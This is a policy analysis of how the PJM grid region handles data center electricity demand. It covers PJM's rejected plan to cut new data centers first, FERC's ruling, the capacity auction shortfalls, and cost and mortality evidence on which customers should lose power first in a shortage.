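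Under the definitions above, the site is still interruptible because its class depends on the terms of its service, not on what its computers do. PJM's planners also never arranged supply for it. If the site were treated as firm that evening, PJM would have to get the same 100 MW of relief from other customers, possibly by shedding load.

The owner can reasonably object that the hospitals' patients never agreed to the bargain. Patients may not know which building holds their records, and the hospitals may have bought the software from a company that rents space there. The owner may not know the records are there either, since a colocation landlord doesn't see what its tenants' servers do. The site may have become critical gradually.

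But a curtailment order limits only the power a site draws from the grid. The owner can stop the other 70 MW of work and keep the records system's critical 30 MW running on generators. Eight hours on generators would burn about 17,000 gallons of diesel. If the generators failed, the hospitals would need a second copy of the system in another region. They should have one anyway, because data centers also lose power in storms.

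Upgrading such sites automatically would also invite abuse. Any owner could take the quick connection, rent a few racks to a clinic and ask for firm service ahead of applicants who had waited for it. If ten 100 MW sites did this, PJM would gain 1,000 MW of firm load with no supply to serve it.

A better rule would let the owner apply for firm service for the 30 MW and leave the other 70 MW non-firm. The owner would join the ordinary queue and pay for any upgrades. Until firm service began, it would have to keep tested generators and fuel for the critical load and tell its tenants that the site's grid supply was interruptible. These requirements would be lighter for a site on interim service, which becomes firm when the upgrades are finished.

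PJM's proposed penalty is a poor fit for this case. If the generators failed to start and the site missed its five-minute deadline, a 120-day suspension would force the hospitals' record systems to run on diesel for four months or shut down. PJM would be reluctant to impose that, and the owner would know it, so a large fine would be a more credible threat for the critical part of a site.

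## The rejected plan to cut data centers without new supply first

The services in PJM's November filing are optional, and a data center that picks one accepts interruption in return for an earlier connection. Three months earlier, PJM had proposed a stricter plan, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS). Resource adequacy means having enough supply to meet peak demand. Under IRAS, PJM could have called on new large sites to cut their power use before other customers, unless those sites brought enough new supply to cover their own demand. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026.

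### An auction that fell short

PJM secures supply through a capacity market, an auction in which power plants and demand response customers bid to be paid for being available at peak demand in a later year. The auction for the year starting in June 2028 ran from June 30 to July 7, 2026, so bidding was under way during the July 2 emergency. PJM bought 138,318 MW but fell 6,831 MW short of its target, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026).

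PJM sets that target high enough that it should have to black out customers on only about one day in ten years. Missing it by less than 5% makes blackouts more likely in a bad summer but far from certain. The gap is still larger than the 6,113 MW of demand response that PJM expected on July 2. (E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* gave the shortfall as about 60 GW, nearly nine times too high.)

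The price had already reached its cap of $325 per MW per day, so PJM could not attract more supply by paying more. At that price, the capacity it bought will cost about $16.4 billion for the year. The previous auction had also hit its cap and fallen 6,623 MW short of the target, which PJM had never missed before.

In its August 13 application for IRAS, PJM (2026) told FERC that supply had grown by about 1,300 MW between the two auctions but demand had grown faster. It forecast that peak load would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers.

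### From a voluntary list to compulsory cuts

The plan began in January 2026 under the name "Connect and Manage". Data centers would connect before there was enough supply for them, and PJM would cut their power when the grid ran short. A task force met five times between March and May to work out the details.

On June 30, PJM's staff dropped the mandatory cuts. Some members had questioned whether PJM had the legal authority to impose them, and the staff feared that a long court fight would delay everything else. The revised plan offered a public list of large sites, which states could use to write their own rules, and let utilities volunteer for early cuts. PJM warned in the same document that if states did nothing, households might bear a disproportionate share of the costs and blackouts.

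Members voted on 11 proposals that day, and none won the two-thirds support it needed. Over the next two weeks, PJM went through the July emergency, and the auction fell short. On July 27, the board brought the compulsory cuts back, citing the worsening supply outlook.

| | June 30 version | July 27 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts before demand response | Only where utilities volunteered | Compulsory in areas with new sites that lack new supply |
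| Size of site | 50 MW at each connection point | 50 MW in total within one mile |
| Registry of large loads | Public, site by site | Open to regulators and utilities, with only totals public |
| Capacity auctions | All data centers counted | From the 2029 delivery year, new growth without new supply left out |

The July wording closed a loophole by counting buildings as one site if they have the same owner and stand within a mile of each other, even if each has its own connection.

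### Which sites counted as new

IRAS would have applied to large sites that went into service after June 1, 2027. The roughly 11 GW of data centers already running in PJM would have kept their existing place in the order of power cuts, so the plan would not have helped on an evening like July 2, 2026 until new sites had opened.

Growth at existing sites was harder to classify. In the board's example, a 30 MW site expands to 60 MW, and only the added 30 MW would count as new. The definition in the August filing covers growth at a site previously below the 50 MW threshold. Read literally, it excludes a 40 MW expansion of a 200 MW campus, although that expansion adds more to the shortage than the 30 MW in the board's example.

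### What counted as new supply

A site could have avoided IRAS if its power supplier had matched the site's peak load with new capacity. PJM discounts a plant's capacity for the chance that it will be unavailable when the grid is short, so a 100 MW solar farm would have covered far less than 100 MW of data center load.

PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), the board's July version, counted new plants, extra output from existing plants, and rebuilt retired plants as new supply. It excluded plants whose owners had merely postponed closing them and plants kept open by a federal emergency order, since neither would add to the region's existing supply. Owners of the new capacity also had to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten years and accept whatever price resulted.

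New demand response also counted as new supply. A data center could have kept its own power on by paying a factory new to demand response to switch off in emergencies.

If the new plant opened late, the data center would have faced cuts until the plant was running. If the plant broke down on a hot evening after opening, the data center would have kept its exemption and the plant's owner would have paid the ordinary penalties. Other customers in the region would have borne the risk of a breakdown, as they do in Ireland unless a connection contract sets different terms.

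PJM set no rule on where new supply had to be, so a new plant near Chicago could have exempted a data center in northern Virginia. That plant would have helped with the regional shortage on July 2 but not with the local one, because the lines into Virginia were full. PJM answered that its transmission planning keeps power deliverable across the region and that states could add their own location rules. The full lines in July make the first claim hard to accept for Virginia.

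### Dividing a cut between zones

Before each year began, PJM would have set the maximum cut it could request at the smaller of the region's capacity shortage and the total new large load without new supply. It would then have divided that maximum among zones in proportion to their new large load without new supply. On the day of a cut, it would have requested only the megawatts it needed.

Suppose zone A has 3 GW of new large load without new supply, and zone B has 1 GW.

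| | Zone A | Zone B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New load without new supply | 3 GW | 1 GW | 4 GW |
| Most PJM can ask for, with a 2 GW shortage | 1.5 GW | 0.5 GW | 2 GW |
| Call on an evening when the region needs 0.8 GW | 0.6 GW | 0.2 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Most PJM can ask for, with a 5 GW shortage | 3 GW | 1 GW | 4 GW |

In the last row, the new data centers cannot cover the whole shortage, so PJM has to find the remaining 1 GW through its usual emergency steps.

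New supply in one zone would also have helped the other. If companies in zone A bring 1 GW of new capacity, the 2 GW shortage falls to 1 GW and zone A's unsupplied load falls to 2 GW. Zone A's share of the remaining shortage is then about 0.67 GW and zone B's is about 0.33 GW, even though companies in zone B have added no capacity.

The yearly limit works badly in a local emergency. Suppose zone B lies behind a full transmission line and needs 0.8 GW of relief. The zone has 1 GW of new load without new supply, but under the July version PJM could cut only the 0.5 GW assigned for the year. PJM would have to get the other 0.3 GW from customers in zone B who had done nothing to cause the regional shortage.

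### Who would have picked the customers

PJM would have told each utility how many megawatts to cut, without naming customers. The utility, working with its state regulator, would have decided which sites to cut and had ten minutes to finish. A site with backup generators could have kept its computers running on them if its permits allowed.

In zone A, three 1 GW campuses could meet a call to cut 1.5 GW by each halving their draw, or by shutting down one campus and half of another. A state might prefer to spread the cut evenly, or to start with the sites that have the cleanest generators.

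Like non-firm service, the arrangement depended on states approving retail terms that allowed such cuts. PJM (2026) told FERC that its plan would encourage but not require states to act, and offered to help draft model retail tariffs.

### Ahead of the customers who are paid to cut

The new step would have come early in an emergency, at level 1. PJM would first have run all available ordinary generation and cut non-firm exports and transmission service. It would then have cut power to the new data centers before calling on the "pre-emergency" group of demand response customers. PJM's Christopher Pilong described IRAS in an affidavit as a step "prior to impacting existing customers", according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (2026).

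That order is awkward because the data centers would have had ten minutes to respond, while some demand response customers need two hours. On July 2, PJM called its two-hour customers at 11:30 a.m., so their cuts were due from 1:30 p.m. To cut the data centers first, PJM would have had to cut them by 1:30 p.m., more than four hours before the peak. If it kept them off until it released everyone else at 9:30 p.m., the cut would have lasted eight hours. PJM's dispatchers could have changed the order, but then the paid customers would have been cut before the data centers.

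Demand response customers also get paid in advance for being available (American Public Power Association, 2026). Under IRAS, a data center would have earned money only when it cut its load, at most half the rate PJM charges suppliers that fail to perform in an emergency. The pre-emergency group gets the same for its cuts.

Other customers in the zone would have funded the payments, with states deciding how to divide the bill. The board reasoned that these customers benefit when data centers are cut first. But households could have paid a data center to go without supply that its owner had never provided. PJM let companies waive the payment, and the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge gave them a reason to. In that pledge, first issued in March 2026, technology companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need.

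### A registry of large loads

Every version of the plan included a list of existing and new sites of 50 MW or more. Utilities would have reported each site's location, opening date, expected growth and new supply. This was the least disputed part of the plan, partly because developers often ask several utilities to power the same project, and each utility may count it in its forecast.

The registry would also have recorded each site's backup generators and their fuel. PJM lacked complete information on these in January, so the registry would have been useful even if PJM had never cut anyone under IRAS. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a fact sheet, adds that the data would help states decide how to divide costs among customers.

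### Keeping new data centers out of the auction

PJM also wanted to stop new data centers from raising the price of capacity for everyone else. Starting with the auction for the year beginning in June 2029, it would have left further large-load growth out of its demand target until each site had matching new supply. For 138,318 MW of capacity, each price increase of $10 per MW per day costs customers about $505 million a year.

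This change would not have lowered bills on its own. The target would still have included the growth already in the forecast for 2028, which was enough to push the last auction to the price cap. Leaving out later growth would have given new plants a chance to catch up, after which the price could fall.

### Why FERC said no

FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland. It rejected both the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity.

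PJM argued that IRAS left retail service to the states because PJM would only tell a utility how many megawatts to cut, much as it already does when it orders load shedding. It also pointed out that FERC had approved a similar arrangement for the Southwest Power Pool.

The first argument is weaker than it seems. When PJM orders load shedding, it sets a zone's share without regard to which customers are in it. Under IRAS, it would have calculated the share from the demand of particular retail customers listed in a registry, and asked for the cut before their neighbors faced any. A state could have told its utility to cut other customers instead, but that would have defeated the purpose of the plan. The Southwest Power Pool comparison is closer, but a site there accepts conditional service to connect sooner, while PJM would have applied its terms to every new site that lacked new supply.

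Discrimination under the Federal Power Act means treating similar customers differently without good reason. Suppose two 60 MW data centers open on the same road, one in May 2027 and the other in July, and neither brings new supply. On a hot evening in 2028, each draws 60 MW from a grid that is short of power, but under the plan PJM could ask for early cuts only for the one that opened in July. A 49 MW site that opened in July would also be exempt from early cuts, as would a new suburb whose air conditioners drew 60 MW.

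PJM replied that new large loads are a separate class because they account for nearly all the growth in demand and their owners could avoid the cuts by paying for new supply. This is a reasonable defense of treating data centers differently from suburbs. It is a weaker defense of treating a May site differently from a July site, though a rule that spares existing customers has to start on some date, and the owner of the later site would have known about it.

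PJM could have addressed the discrimination concern by redefining the class. The problem of state authority is harder to fix because the plan's purpose was to decide which retail customers lose power first. PJM's staff had foreseen that problem in June, and FERC ruled 57 days after the filing.

Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reported that FERC kept two small pieces of the plan. FERC could reject parts of the proposal and keep the rest because PJM had agreed to that in advance. The pieces it kept are most likely the registry and the definition of a large load. PJM had said the registry could stand alone, whereas the change to the auctions depended on the rules for new capacity that FERC rejected.

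### Who wanted what

PJM's independent market monitor wanted a stricter rule and had filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it lacked the supply to serve. FERC denied the complaint in March, noting that PJM has to identify shortfalls but is not required to solve them, according to RTO Insider. IRAS could be seen as a middle course between the monitor's proposal and the voluntary list that PJM's staff preferred in June.

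States supported PJM's goal more than federal control over how to reach it. In January, all 13 governors in PJM's region signed a statement of principles with the White House that called for protecting households from the cost of new data centers. But state regulators had opposed the Energy Department's proposal to extend FERC's authority over large loads, White & Case notes. When a group of state legislators wrote to PJM that summer, PJM (2026) replied that its plans left room for state policies but that large loads would have to bring new generation to get firm service.

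Consumer advocates were watching the auctions, where a forecast that includes data centers that never open can raise everyone's bill. In August, Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, asked PJM to confirm that it could still adjust its figures for the December auction as it learned more about large loads (quoted in the reply from PJM's chief executive, Mills 2026).

Data center companies told PJM that they needed settled rules before they could sign contracts for new generation, according to PJM's application. By July, 38 of them had joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. IRAS would have posed little risk to a company that kept the pledge, since its sites would have had new supply. But the pledge is voluntary, and under IRAS a company that broke it would have risked having its sites cut first.

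The Energy Department intervened in October on PJM's other plan, an emergency purchase of new capacity. DOE's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to make large users pay for the plants that serve them. Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026) reports that, in the same filing, the department wanted PJM to track projects that companies delay, shrink or cancel, so that the costs fall on those responsible.

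### A shrinking emergency purchase

PJM had filed that second plan, the Reliability Backstop Procurement, on July 31. Under it, PJM would hold a one-time auction for new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. The average price would be at most $555 per MW per day, 71% above the cap in the ordinary auction. Buying the full 6,831 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year. PJM would charge each area according to its forecast growth between 2026 and 2028, and states would decide what share of the bill data centers pay.

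FERC approved only part of this in late September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction just before it was due to open. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM then revised the plan. Analysts at the bank Jefferies said the new version might buy as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads (cited in Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

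That is a reduction of up to 91% in about three months, which suggests that much of the shortage behind both plans came from data centers that utilities no longer expect by 2028. It also means PJM might have gained little from IRAS. If the final shortage for 2028 were 630 MW, PJM could have asked for no more than that all year. In the example above, zone A's share would have been about 470 MW and zone B's about 160 MW. The July emergency came from actual load rather than a forecasting error, but that load was at sites that IRAS would have exempted.

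PJM's main replacement for the plan is the set of optional services it filed in November. Their legal footing is firmer because a utility requests non-firm service for a site that has agreed to limit its draw, so PJM no longer has to rank retail customers who have made no such agreement. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) describes a joint review of large loads and new power plants, which would also make it easier to pair the two.

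Optional service does not cover a company that insists on firm power and brings no supply. The ruling leaves that case largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Virginia's regulator has announced workshops on the subject, and New Jersey has passed a law on cutting large users' demand at peak times. For the year that begins in June 2027, PJM bought 6,623 MW less than its target. A data center that opens that month with firm service will have the same protection from load shedding as the homes around it, unless its state has written a different rule. PJM could still order it to switch to its own generators if the Energy Department allowed that again.

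## Who should lose power first

FERC rejected PJM's plan for legal reasons, so the ruling left open whether data centers ought to lose power before households do. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. New large loads, most of them data centers, cause the shortage.
2. Cutting a data center does less harm than cutting off homes that use the same amount of power.
3. Data centers can prepare for a cut or accept payment for one, and most households cannot.
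4. Grid operators and utilities can carry out the cuts.

Someone who accepts only the claim about causes has a reason to cut power to new data centers but not old ones. The claim about harm, if true, applies to data centers of any age. The claims about preparation and workability can justify a cut only when combined with one of those two, because a customer's ability to cope with a cut is not in itself a reason to impose one.

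### Whether data centers cause the shortage

Nearly all the growth in PJM's forecast comes from data centers, but a shortage occurs only if supply fails to keep up. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall for the year starting in June 2027 to both a surge in data center load and global supply chain problems. PJM bought enough capacity for a reserve margin of 14.4%, below its 20% target. In the next auction, the price again reached its cap, but only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared, according to Power Magazine.

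PJM's market rules may be partly responsible. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), by New Jersey's utility regulator, cites PJM's conclusion that its current market cannot secure enough supply because it commits to a price for only one year. A one-year price is a poor basis for borrowing to build a gas plant that will take decades to pay off.

There is also no physical basis for blaming a shortage on one use of power rather than another. If a region is 1 GW short, it would have had enough power with 1 GW less demand from data centers, but also with 1 GW less from air conditioning.

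The better reply is that responsibility depends on who could have avoided the problem. A company deciding in 2026 where to put a 500 MW site knows that PJM is short of supply, and it can choose another region, wait, or bring its own power plant. A family running its air conditioner at 97°F has no comparable choice. This reasoning fits sites planned since the shortage became visible, but it fits poorly with much of the 11 GW of data centers already running, which connected when PJM had power to spare. Record heat also contributed about as much as data centers did to the July 2 emergency. The argument therefore supports cutting new large loads first, regardless of what they produce, but gives little reason to cut older data centers first.

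### What an hour without power costs

Economists measure the harm of an outage by the value of lost load, the estimated cost to a customer of each megawatt-hour not delivered. The Alaska Center for Energy and Power's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL)* defines it as what customers would pay to avoid an outage, or what they would accept as compensation for one. The two amounts can differ widely. For example, a family with only $50 to spare can't pay $500 to keep its air conditioner on, but it might well refuse $500 to go without it.

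Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) surveyed about 3,000 households and 1,700 businesses in Texas. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) used responses from more than 4,000 households and about 5,000 other customers around the country, including customers of Dominion and Exelon. The table gives both studies' estimates per MWh.

| Outage | Households, Texas | Households, national | Small businesses, Texas | Larger businesses, Texas | All non-residential, national |
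|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $3,303 | $5,030 | $407,229 | $12,783 | $100,000 |
| 8 hours | $1,407 | $3,070 | $195,591 | $6,507 | $52,000 |

The figure for small businesses is so high because a shop that loses $1,549 in a two-hour outage uses very little electricity. Taken at face value, these numbers support blacking out homes first. Brattle also groups data centers with refineries in a sector where the average outage costs $50,180, more than five times the cost to a manufacturer.

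However, that $50,180 is the loss for a whole site. For a site drawing 50 MW, a one-hour outage would cost about $1,000 per MWh, which is less than the figure for a household. Brattle also had only 36 responses from large customers and had to add data from another survey, so its estimate is weak evidence about data centers.

A utility cannot black out only homes, because it switches off whole circuits, and most circuits also serve shops, clinics and workshops. Brattle calculated that a four-hour outage costs customers on these local circuits an average of $24,230 per MWh, leaving out those connected directly to high-voltage lines. Without small businesses, whose figure Brattle calls very large, the average is still about $15,000. An idle data center loses about $1,800 per MWh in chip rent, or $1,700 if a GPU is worth $2.40 an hour, the lower bound used in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy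 Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). By the surveys' measure, then, an ordinary rolling blackout does roughly eight to fourteen times as much harm as pausing computing that uses the same amount of electricity.

On a street with only houses, an outage costs nearly the same per MWh as cutting power to a data center, since Texas households put the cost of a four-hour outage at $2,039 per MWh. The value of computing also varies widely with region, time and reliability, as Billimoria and Byers (2026) found in *Bits-to-Watts*. The newsletter *The Compute Heat Rate* estimates it at $250 to over $3,000 per MWh, depending on the kind of work. Few cuts avoid losing valuable work. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) cites a record of 155,410 GPUs in which the work eligible for curtailment averaged only about 6% of a facility's power.

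But the household figure is a poor measure of harm. The average Texas household would pay $14 to avoid four hours without power, and Brattle notes in its review of earlier studies that low figures may reflect a lower ability to pay. A poor family in a hot apartment may be able to pay the least even though an outage could harm it the most.

### Deaths when the power fails in a heat wave

Stated prices also leave out much of the risk of death. In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) simulated five-day heat waves, based on past ones, in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix. In their blackout scenario, each city loses all power for 48 hours and regains it gradually over the next 72. They modeled indoor temperatures in each type of home, combined them with surveys of how people spend their day, and converted the result into an equivalent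 outdoor temperature so they could apply published estimates of how deaths rise with outdoor heat.

| City | Heat deaths with power | Heat deaths with the blackout | Extra deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Detroit | 107 | 221 | 16 |
| Phoenix | 19 | About 13,250 | About 915 |

A blackout is much worse in Phoenix because the outdoor temperature reached 45°C, nightly lows averaged 32°C, and nearly every home depends on air conditioning. Without power, the average temperature residents experience rises by more than 6°C, about three times the increase in the other cities. Detroit has many deaths even with the power on because only about half its homes have central air conditioning.

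The Phoenix estimate of 13,250 deaths should not be taken as a forecast. Stone and colleagues assumed that everyone stays home and that nobody opens cooling centers or evacuates the sick. In Larsen and colleagues' survey, most households said they would temporarily move elsewhere if an outage lasted over 24 hours. The estimate also extrapolates from data collected while the grid was working to conditions nobody has measured. On the other hand, it leaves out the effect of overwhelmed hospitals, even though the model implies more than 800,000 emergency visits in a city with fewer than 3,000 emergency beds. The true toll could be several times smaller than the estimate and still be a catastrophe.

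The cost of these deaths can be compared very roughly with the cost of idle computing. If each home has 2.5 people and draws 2 kW, the average outage lasts 84 hours, and each avoided death is valued at $10 million, which is in the range US regulators use, the extra deaths cost about $1,400 per MWh in Atlanta, $24,000 in Detroit and $1.4 million in Phoenix. Heat waves in the mid-Atlantic states are more like those in Atlanta and Detroit than those in Phoenix. Even there, the cost of the deaths is added to the losses customers reported in the surveys, while pausing computing costs about $1,800 per MWh.

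When a grid operator orders cuts in a shortage, utilities try to rotate the outages. A house takes hours to heat up, so an outage of an hour or two kills far fewer people per MWh lost than a long citywide blackout. How well rotation works depends on how much load utilities can rotate. Suppose a utility serves 10 GW, with 3 GW at data centers, 2 GW on circuits it has to protect, and 5 GW on ordinary circuits. If it must shed 3 GW and leaves the data centers alone, 60% of the ordinary circuits are off at any moment, and each home on them gets power for two hours in five. If it cuts off the data centers first, no home loses power. In Texas in February 2021, the cuts were so deep that utilities could not rotate them, and some homes went without power for days.

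The evidence on harm therefore favors cutting data centers first, and the case gets stronger as the shortage gets longer and deeper. The case is weakest for a brief shortage in which a few residential streets each lose power for an hour.

### Preparation, payment and control

A data center usually has batteries, generators and staff on duty. Households have much less, but 80% of those in Brattle's survey said advance warning would be useful. With it, a family can cool the house in the afternoon or take an elderly relative somewhere safer. Warning also cuts the cost of an outage by about 20% for larger firms and at least 35% for small ones.

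If payment makes a power cut fair, utilities could also pay households to accept cuts. Some already pay households to let them adjust their air conditioners, which is reasonable if the thermostat is set three degrees higher and the household can opt out. Paying to disconnect a household is harder to justify. A data center's owner can calculate the revenue it would lose in four hours, but a person with heart disease cannot sensibly put a price on four hours in a sweltering bedroom, and the poorest households would accept the lowest payments. Payment can therefore make a cut fair to a data center's owner, but less so to its tenants and users, who never agreed to the cuts.

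Disconnecting a 100 MW site can take a single breaker, while cutting the same load from homes that each draw 4 kW means switching off 25,000 of them. Even so, Brattle reports that Texas utilities generally did not cut off customers connected directly to high-voltage lines, even in long and deep shortages, because their blackout plans covered local circuits instead. Those customers use 58% of the electricity that large businesses consume. Texas has since changed the rule, but only for new sites.

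Rules elsewhere are uneven. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) found that only Southern Company, which owns utilities in the Southeast, and California's grid operator had requirements covering ordinary curtailment and automatic disconnection for both low frequency and low voltage. Dominion requires data center applicants to disclose whether their generators or batteries could help in an emergency. Operators would have to stagger large cuts to avoid a repeat of what happened in northern Virginia, where thousands of megawatts of demand dropped off at once. The obstacle to these measures is the legal one that defeated PJM's plan, not technical difficulty.

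### Five principles on the same evening

The four premises mix several ideas of fairness. Pulled apart, they give at least five principles for deciding who goes first:

- **Cost causation:** the customers whose demand outgrew the supply lose power first.
- **Last to connect:** the newest customers lose power first.
- **Least harm:** power goes off where its loss does the least damage.
- **Equal treatment:** customers in the same class of service share the cuts equally.
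- **Prior consent for pay:** those who agreed in advance to a cut, in return for money or an earlier connection, go before everyone else.

A data center that opened last year, trains AI models, brought no new supply and signed up for interruptible service is an easy case. If its region is short of power on a July evening with every available generator running, all five principles support cutting it off before homes. It added to the shortage, it arrived late, and its training runs can be delayed. It also agreed to be interrupted, which puts it in a different class from firm customers, so even equal treatment allows the cut.

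They disagree about customers with firm service. In the next table, the older data center opened in 2012 and now trains AI models, while the one running hospital systems opened in 2018. The smelter and the site whose owner paid for a new power plant of matching capacity both opened this year.

| Customer | Cost causation | Last to connect | Least harm | Equal treatment | Prior consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
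| Older data center | Late | Late | Early | Shares the cut | Only if it sells |
| New aluminum smelter | Early | Early | Early, for a few hours | Shares the cut | Only if it sells |
| Data center with hospital systems | Late | Middle | Late | Shares the cut | Only if it sells |
| Site with its own plant | Late | Early | Early | Shares the cut | Only if it sells |
| Established homes | Late | Late | Late | Share the cut | Only if they sell |

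The last two columns are the same in every row because equal treatment and consent depend entirely on the terms of service. This makes both easy to apply, but it also means that both treat a hospital's records and a training run alike unless a contract or tariff already distinguishes them.

**A new 100 MW smelter** adds as much to the peak as a 100 MW data center, so the argument about causes is not really about AI, and a rule against new large loads would cover both. To limit harm, the smelter should lose power before the data center in a brief shortage. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so at an assumed price of $2,800 a tonne, each MWh yields $200 of metal, a ninth of the value of the computing. *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?*, from the same newsletter on computing and power, reports that smelters shut down when power reaches $60 to $80 per MWh.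 But after about four or five hours without power, the metal starts to solidify in the pots, and restarting them can cost many millions of dollars, so past that point the data center should be cut instead.

A government might still want to protect the smelter to preserve jobs or secure metal supplies. *Who Gets the Megawatt?* asks whether the highest bidder for power is also its most valuable user. That question is useful to planners choosing what to connect, but dispatchers with ten minutes to act cannot answer it.

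**The data center with hospital systems** is a hard case only if the whole building must keep or lose power together. The least-harm principle would keep power on for the part that runs the hospital records and cut the rest. The other principles give no basis for treating the two parts differently, and "last to connect" would cut this site before an older one that trains chatbots.

A site with its own plant has left the region no shorter of power than before, so cost causation treats it like an established customer. If the plant breaks down during the emergency, the site draws 100 MW that nobody else planned to supply, but that doesn't justify cutting it first. Other customers' plants break down too, and nobody traces those outages to particular homes. PJM already discounts capacity for expected breakdowns, so an owner that bought enough to allow for the discount has paid for the ordinary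 risk of failure and should be treated like everyone else. The "last to connect" rule ignores this, which is a serious fault because it removes the reason to build a plant.

**Older data centers** matter most, because they accounted for nearly all the data center load on PJM's grid in July 2026. They did not cause the shortage, they waited their turn, and they hold firm service. The only reason to cut them first is that doing so would cause the least harm, and the evidence for that is good. I would pay them to agree to cuts. At $1,800 per MWh, cutting 1,000 MW for four hours would cost $7.2 million, or about 11 cents for each of the 67 million people in PJM's region. Blacking out ordinary circuits for the same 4,000 MWh would cost about $97 million by Brattle's estimate. Older sites could hold out for a higher price, so the operator should sign contracts well before summer. It should also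 keep in reserve an order for the sites to switch to backup generators, which would expose neighbors to some diesel smoke.

Cutting power to the newest customers first has the advantage that nobody can dispute connection dates. Western US water law uses a similar rule in droughts, serving the oldest claims first. But the rule would black out a new suburb before a 14-year-old data center, and that order would hold for as long as the data center stood.

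A least-harm rule needs much better information than a rule based on dates, and it can go wrong if the operator uses cost as a stand-in for harm. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) used invented data to simulate a day of shortage for two groups of customers, one of which had medical or accessibility needs. A controller that minimized a weighted cost put 65% of the lost energy on the vulnerable group. Capping the disparity between the groups reduced that share to 19% without changing the total cut. The simulation's cost weights disadvantaged the vulnerable group from the start, so the result shows that this can happen but not how common it is. *Fairly Wired* (2025) also points out that most methods for sharing out cuts work at the level of an area's supply point and are often unfair to individual homes.

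Economists use the term "priority service" for supply terms that build in consent by letting customers choose how interruptible they want to be. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) applies the idea within a single data center, dividing its load into a firm share, a share that can move to another time or place, and an interruptible share.

### Who pays for the shortage

A region that is short of power can also share the burden through electric bills, where the principle that customers should pay the costs they cause applies more strongly than it does in a blackout. PJM's independent market monitor estimates the effect of data centers by comparing the cost of an auction with what it would have been without them. By that method, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions, according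 to Utility Dive.

The $6.3 billion is about $94 for each person in the region, but households do not pay all of it because data centers also buy capacity. If data centers made up 15% of the load, they would pay about $2.5 billion of the $16.4 billion, and other customers would pay about $3.8 billion more than they would without data centers. Utilities that own their plants or have long-term contracts also avoid paying part of the auction price.

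The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that did not exist yet, Utility Dive reported.

Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from the year before, according to Utility Dive. Capacity costs rose 262% but were still only 16% of the total, and energy costs rose by more in dollars.

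Outside PJM, the effect on bills is much harder to find. Powell (2026) explains why using the average rate, which is a utility's total cost divided by the electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion and sells 10 million MWh, so its average rate is $100 per MWh. A data center that buys another million MWh lowers the rate to about $96 if serving it costs $60 million, because it helps pay for existing lines and plants. If serving it costs $150 million, the rate rises to about $105.

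A University of Southern California study cited by Powell linked new data centers to price increases of 0.6% at municipal utilities and 0.4% at cooperatives. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory finding that load growth has generally not coincided with higher rates, except in PJM, probably because PJM has little spare supply left for new customers to help pay for. Even so, household rates rose 27% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 19% for commercial and industrial customers, according to Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group (2026). They suggest that the gap may reflect the higher cost of serving small customers or states' wish to attract industry.

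### Special rates and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

States can keep these costs away from households by giving large sites their own rate class. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), from Vanderbilt, sets the goal that new data centers not raise rates for homes and smaller businesses. The main tool is a minimum charge. If a site reserves 100 MW and uses only 40, the utility has still built for 100, and an ordinary tariff may leave other customers to pay for much of the unused 60. A minimum charge of 80% would make the site pay for at least 80 MW. In Virginia, Dominion will have a separate class for new customers of 25 MW or more from January 2027, according to Compute Law Blog. The blog also describes a 2026 state law that lets utilities delay service to protect reliability, a mild form of "last to connect".

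Besides promising new generation, the technology companies commit in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) to pay for upgrades to the wires and for the power built for them whether they use it or not. They also promise local jobs and help for the grid in emergencies. In July the government opened the pledge to utilities, developers and states, according to EPA (2026).

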